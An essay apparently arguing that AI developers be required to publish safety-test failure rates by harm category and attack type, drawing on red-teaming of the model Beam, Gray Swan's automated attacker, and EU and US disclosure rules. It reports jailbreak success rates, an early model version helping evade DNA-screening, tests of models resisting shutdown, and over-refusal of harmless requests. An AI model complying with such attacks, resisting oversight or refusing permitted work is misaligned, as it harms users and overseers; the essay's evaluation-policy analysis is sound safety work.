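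Reflection's abstract gives only the average refusal rate, 88.9%. In the table, Beam is weakest on biological weapons and strongest on adult sexual content, roughly the opposite of what most people would want. Biological weapons were also the weakest category for eight of the other 12 models. Beam's average failure rate is 3.3 points lower than Muse Glimmer's, but half of that lead comes from sexual content, and Muse Glimmer fails less often on biological and nuclear weapons.

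Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Each category has 30 harmful single messages and 40 conversations with at least one harmful turn. If that makes about 100 harmful requests, Beam's 16.7% has a margin of error of around 7 points, or somewhat less because Reflection ran everything three times. The category tables don't include margins of error, although Reflection reports them for its tests of whether models resist shutdown and oversight. The strict scoring also counts a reply as a failure if it answers a harmful request, even if it leaves out the dangerous details, and biology may have more requests that a model can answer this way.

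### Why one rate per domain isn't enough

Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated agent called Shade, which made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. For each domain, the *Beam Model Technical Report* charts the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that Shade broke at least once. Attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, but Shade still broke most scenarios in cyber, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. It broke fewer than half in biology and chemistry.

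Suppose an attacker tries 50 scenarios and stops after the first success in each. It succeeds on the 20th attempt in 40 of them and fails in all 200 attempts in each of the other ten. The success rate per attempt is 1.4% (40 successes in 2,800 attempts), which looks reassuring even though the model failed in 80% of scenarios.

Reporting only the 80% would omit just as much. The figure would be the same if every break had taken a single attempt, in which case a provider that bans accounts after several suspicious requests would have had no chance to stop the attack. A deployer needs the first rate to judge how much effort an attack takes and the second to judge whether that effort eventually succeeds.

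To interpret the 0.41% for Fable 5, readers need to be told which rate it is. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the model is very hard to hijack. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

Reflection also gives inconsistent scenario counts. It says Gray Swan used 50 biology scenarios and 50 chemistry scenarios, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150 for each. Perhaps Gray Swan drew each set of 50 from a pool of 150. Calculating a margin of error requires knowing how many scenarios Gray Swan used.

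### What the law asks for

None of the main rules requires developers to publish success rates by category.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring developers to report results by category. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories that develop the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each one, including evaluation results and sample inputs and outputs. They have to publish a summary, with "high-level descriptions" of the results, only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

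California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what they remove. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law.

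A developer could comply with either state law by writing that its tests found no unacceptable risk of a catastrophe. Both laws also define catastrophe in terms of mass casualties or very large financial losses, so they don't cover fraud, harassment or most self-harm.

There is no equivalent federal law, although frontier AI bills are pending in Congress as of December 2026. An executive order from June set up a voluntary review before release and a process for benchmarking cyber capabilities, but that process is classified, so it won't help buyers.

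### The case for a duty

The main argument for requiring this is that buyers can't weight the rates for each category unless they can see them. The online shop in the earlier example ran 400 attacks on each model to find out how often refund fraud succeeded against it. A large company can do that, but thousands of small ones can't, and it would be wasteful if they all did, since the developer has probably run similar tests already. The shop would still need to test the finished product, but it could use published rates to choose two or three models worth testing.

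A second argument is that developers decide what to test and how to describe it. For example, Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes jailbreak scores from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. The scores fell from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, which means failures rose fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%. The card's explanation mentions "a regression in some cases under the illicit category", so a buyer can tell which category got worse but not by how much. OpenAI also attributes some of the errors to the grader.

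The scores came from a test that OpenAI had filtered to remove examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, handled safely. Filtering is a sensible way to keep a test informative, and it makes the company look worse, but it changes what the failure rate means. If a model fails on 40 of 1,000 examples and OpenAI drops 600 that no model fails on, the failure rate goes from 4% to 10%.

Reporting by category would fix the first of these problems but not the second, because a developer that picks its own requests can pick easy ones for every category. The complaint about self-chosen tests is therefore an argument for outside testing, or at least for having developers name the test and describe how they chose the examples.

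### Would a public table help attackers?

The most serious objection is that attackers can use a table of weaknesses to choose their attacks. How much it helps them depends on which part of the profile it covers.

Reporting results by category gives attackers only a little extra help. Most attackers already know what harm they want to cause, and they can use the rate for that harm to choose a model. Reflection's tables, for example, show that DeepSeek V4 Flash refused only 24.4% of requests about biological weapons. But an attacker could learn much the same thing in an hour or so by asking each of the 13 models a few questions, and several public leaderboards already rank models by domain.

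Rates by attack type are more useful to an attacker, because choosing a technique is the part that takes work. But an attacker who reads a row labelled "multi-turn conversation" still has a lot to do before they have a working prompt. The main danger is in publishing more specific results, such as a table that names the one disguise that works on two thirds of requests about a particular weapon.

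The developer of a closed model can also fix a weakness before publishing the rate. According to OpenAI's summary of its GPT-6.2 card, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after it noticed that their jailbreak resistance had got worse. Reporting a weakness after such a change gives attackers little help. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the objection to publishing ought to be strongest there. Yet Reflection, whose model is open-weight, published the fuller tables. Its readers can also download the model and run the attacks themselves, so secrecy would have done little to protect it.

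### Small, disputed and trained-for categories

The other objections are about the quality of the numbers. One is that rates for small categories are imprecise, as Reflection's own results show. It tested Beam in three numerical formats, two of them compressed to save memory. The overall refusal rates were 88.9%, 89.7% and 88.5%, but rates for single categories moved by up to 3.3 points with no consistent direction. A gap of that size between two different models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

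People also disagree about what belongs in a category. Gray Swan's chemistry scenarios include illicit drugs, which make up 30 of the 150 in the breakdown. Reflection's own test puts controlled substances under illegal activities. So the same request could count against Beam in chemistry in one part of the report and in illegal activities in another.

A law that only required developers to report "the biology rate" would let them choose between tests with different results. Beam, for example, refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful biological requests in Reflection's test, but refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk requests in BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

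Finally, developers train for what they have to report. Reflection trained Beam to refuse using a judge with nearly the same pass-or-fail rule as the test on which Beam then came first. It also used that test to guide decisions during training. Two of the three firms that supplied the test's conversations also attacked Beam for Reflection, and Reflection put failures from earlier rounds into the training data. None of this is improper, and it may well have made Beam safer, but first place on this test is weaker evidence than a good result on someone else's test. On BioTIER, Beam came second of 13, well behind Muse Glimmer's 77.1%.

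These are good reasons to report results in broad categories, with counts and uncertainty intervals, and to name the test, but they are weaker reasons to publish a single average, which has the same problems in a form readers can't see.

### Partial disclosure

Developers could give the full results only to people who agree to keep them private. This can help them fix weaknesses before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October to several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With the external classifiers off, an early version rarely refused to help with a task about getting dangerous DNA sequences past suppliers' screening. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

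The version with full production safeguards had refused the task both before and after the fix, so an ordinary table of results for the finished product would have shown no failures in that row either time. Only an evaluator who could switch off each layer of protection separately would have found that one was missing.

Confidential tables of results by category are less useful to buyers. A bank can ask for one under a non-disclosure agreement, but a small shop probably won't get a reply. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access may also hesitate to criticise it in public, although SecureBio did publish this finding two weeks after the release.

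A developer could instead publish results for broad categories, about as coarse as Gray Swan's five harm domains for Beam, and keep the finer ones private. But a good average can hide a poor result in one subcategory, as it would have for misinformation in Fable 5 if Franco had reported only ten categories. To reduce this problem, the developer could also publish the worst subcategory's rate without naming the subcategory, which would warn buyers and give attackers little help.

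For the most serious harms, a developer could publish only whether the model stayed below a maximum rate, together with the number of attempts. That maximum has to be absolute, because if developers only compared their models with similar ones, every model could pass even if none were safe. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under Reflection's framework means no material increase in risk compared with similar open-weight models. Beam can earn that rating while answering about a third of BioTIER's high-risk requests, because most of its rivals answer nearly two thirds or more.

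### A minimal table

A useful public table could be quite short. This one is for an invented model. Each row covers 150 harmful requests, and the adaptive attacker gets 200 attempts at each:

| Category | Attack type | Successful attempts | Requests broken | 95% interval | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0% to 2.5% | 18 of 150 |
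| Biological weapons | Adaptive | 60 of 30,000 | 24 of 150 | 11% to 23% | 18 of 150 |
| Fraud | Adaptive | 450 of 30,000 | 105 of 150 | 62% to 77% | 5 of 150 |

A note above the table would list the details that apply to every row: the model's exact version, which filters were on, the test dates, and the judge and its error rates.

The category column needs a definition or a link to the requests, so that readers can see whether drugs count as chemistry. The attack type must be included because it can reverse a comparison between models. Beam failed on 11% of harmful requests in Reflection's conversations, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on 30%. But when a simulated user spent up to 15 turns trying to persuade an agent with tools to do something harmful, Beam complied in 14.5% of cases and DeepSeek in 4.4%.

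Developers should report attempts and successes as counts, because readers can't recover counts from a percentage alone. With counts, readers can calculate percentages, merge categories or apply different weights. The table needs both the number of attempts and the number of requests tested, for the reasons Gray Swan's results show. The confidence interval should be for the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, because 200 attempts at one request aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence.

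Results by category need a column or note about the judge because its mistakes can create apparent differences between categories. Reflection checked its judge against people on 600 replies and found 91.5% agreement. That is better than most developers manage, but 600 replies is only about 40 per category, too few to show whether the judge is much worse at biology than at hate speech.

Readers can use the last column to check whether a low failure rate comes from refusing everything. The harmless requests should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, as they do in Artificial Analysis's index. Beam failed to answer 18.5% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects but refused or redirected only 3.4% of ordinary chat messages, so the second figure wouldn't help a biology teacher estimate how often Beam would fail to answer harmless biology questions.

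The version and date matter because one name can cover several models. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, while its coding tool, Codex, kept using the July versions under the same names. Safeguards also change separately from the model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's did at launch. A rate without a date could describe a product that is no longer sold.

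A table covering five broad domains and three attack types would have 15 rows. A law could require those rows from the largest developers and leave the finer categories and the successful prompts to evaluators. It should also let a developer delay a row for a few weeks while it fixes a newly found weakness, as long as it then publishes the results from before and after the fix. The cost of testing is a weak objection, since Reflection had never released a model before and still ran most of the tests needed for such a table.
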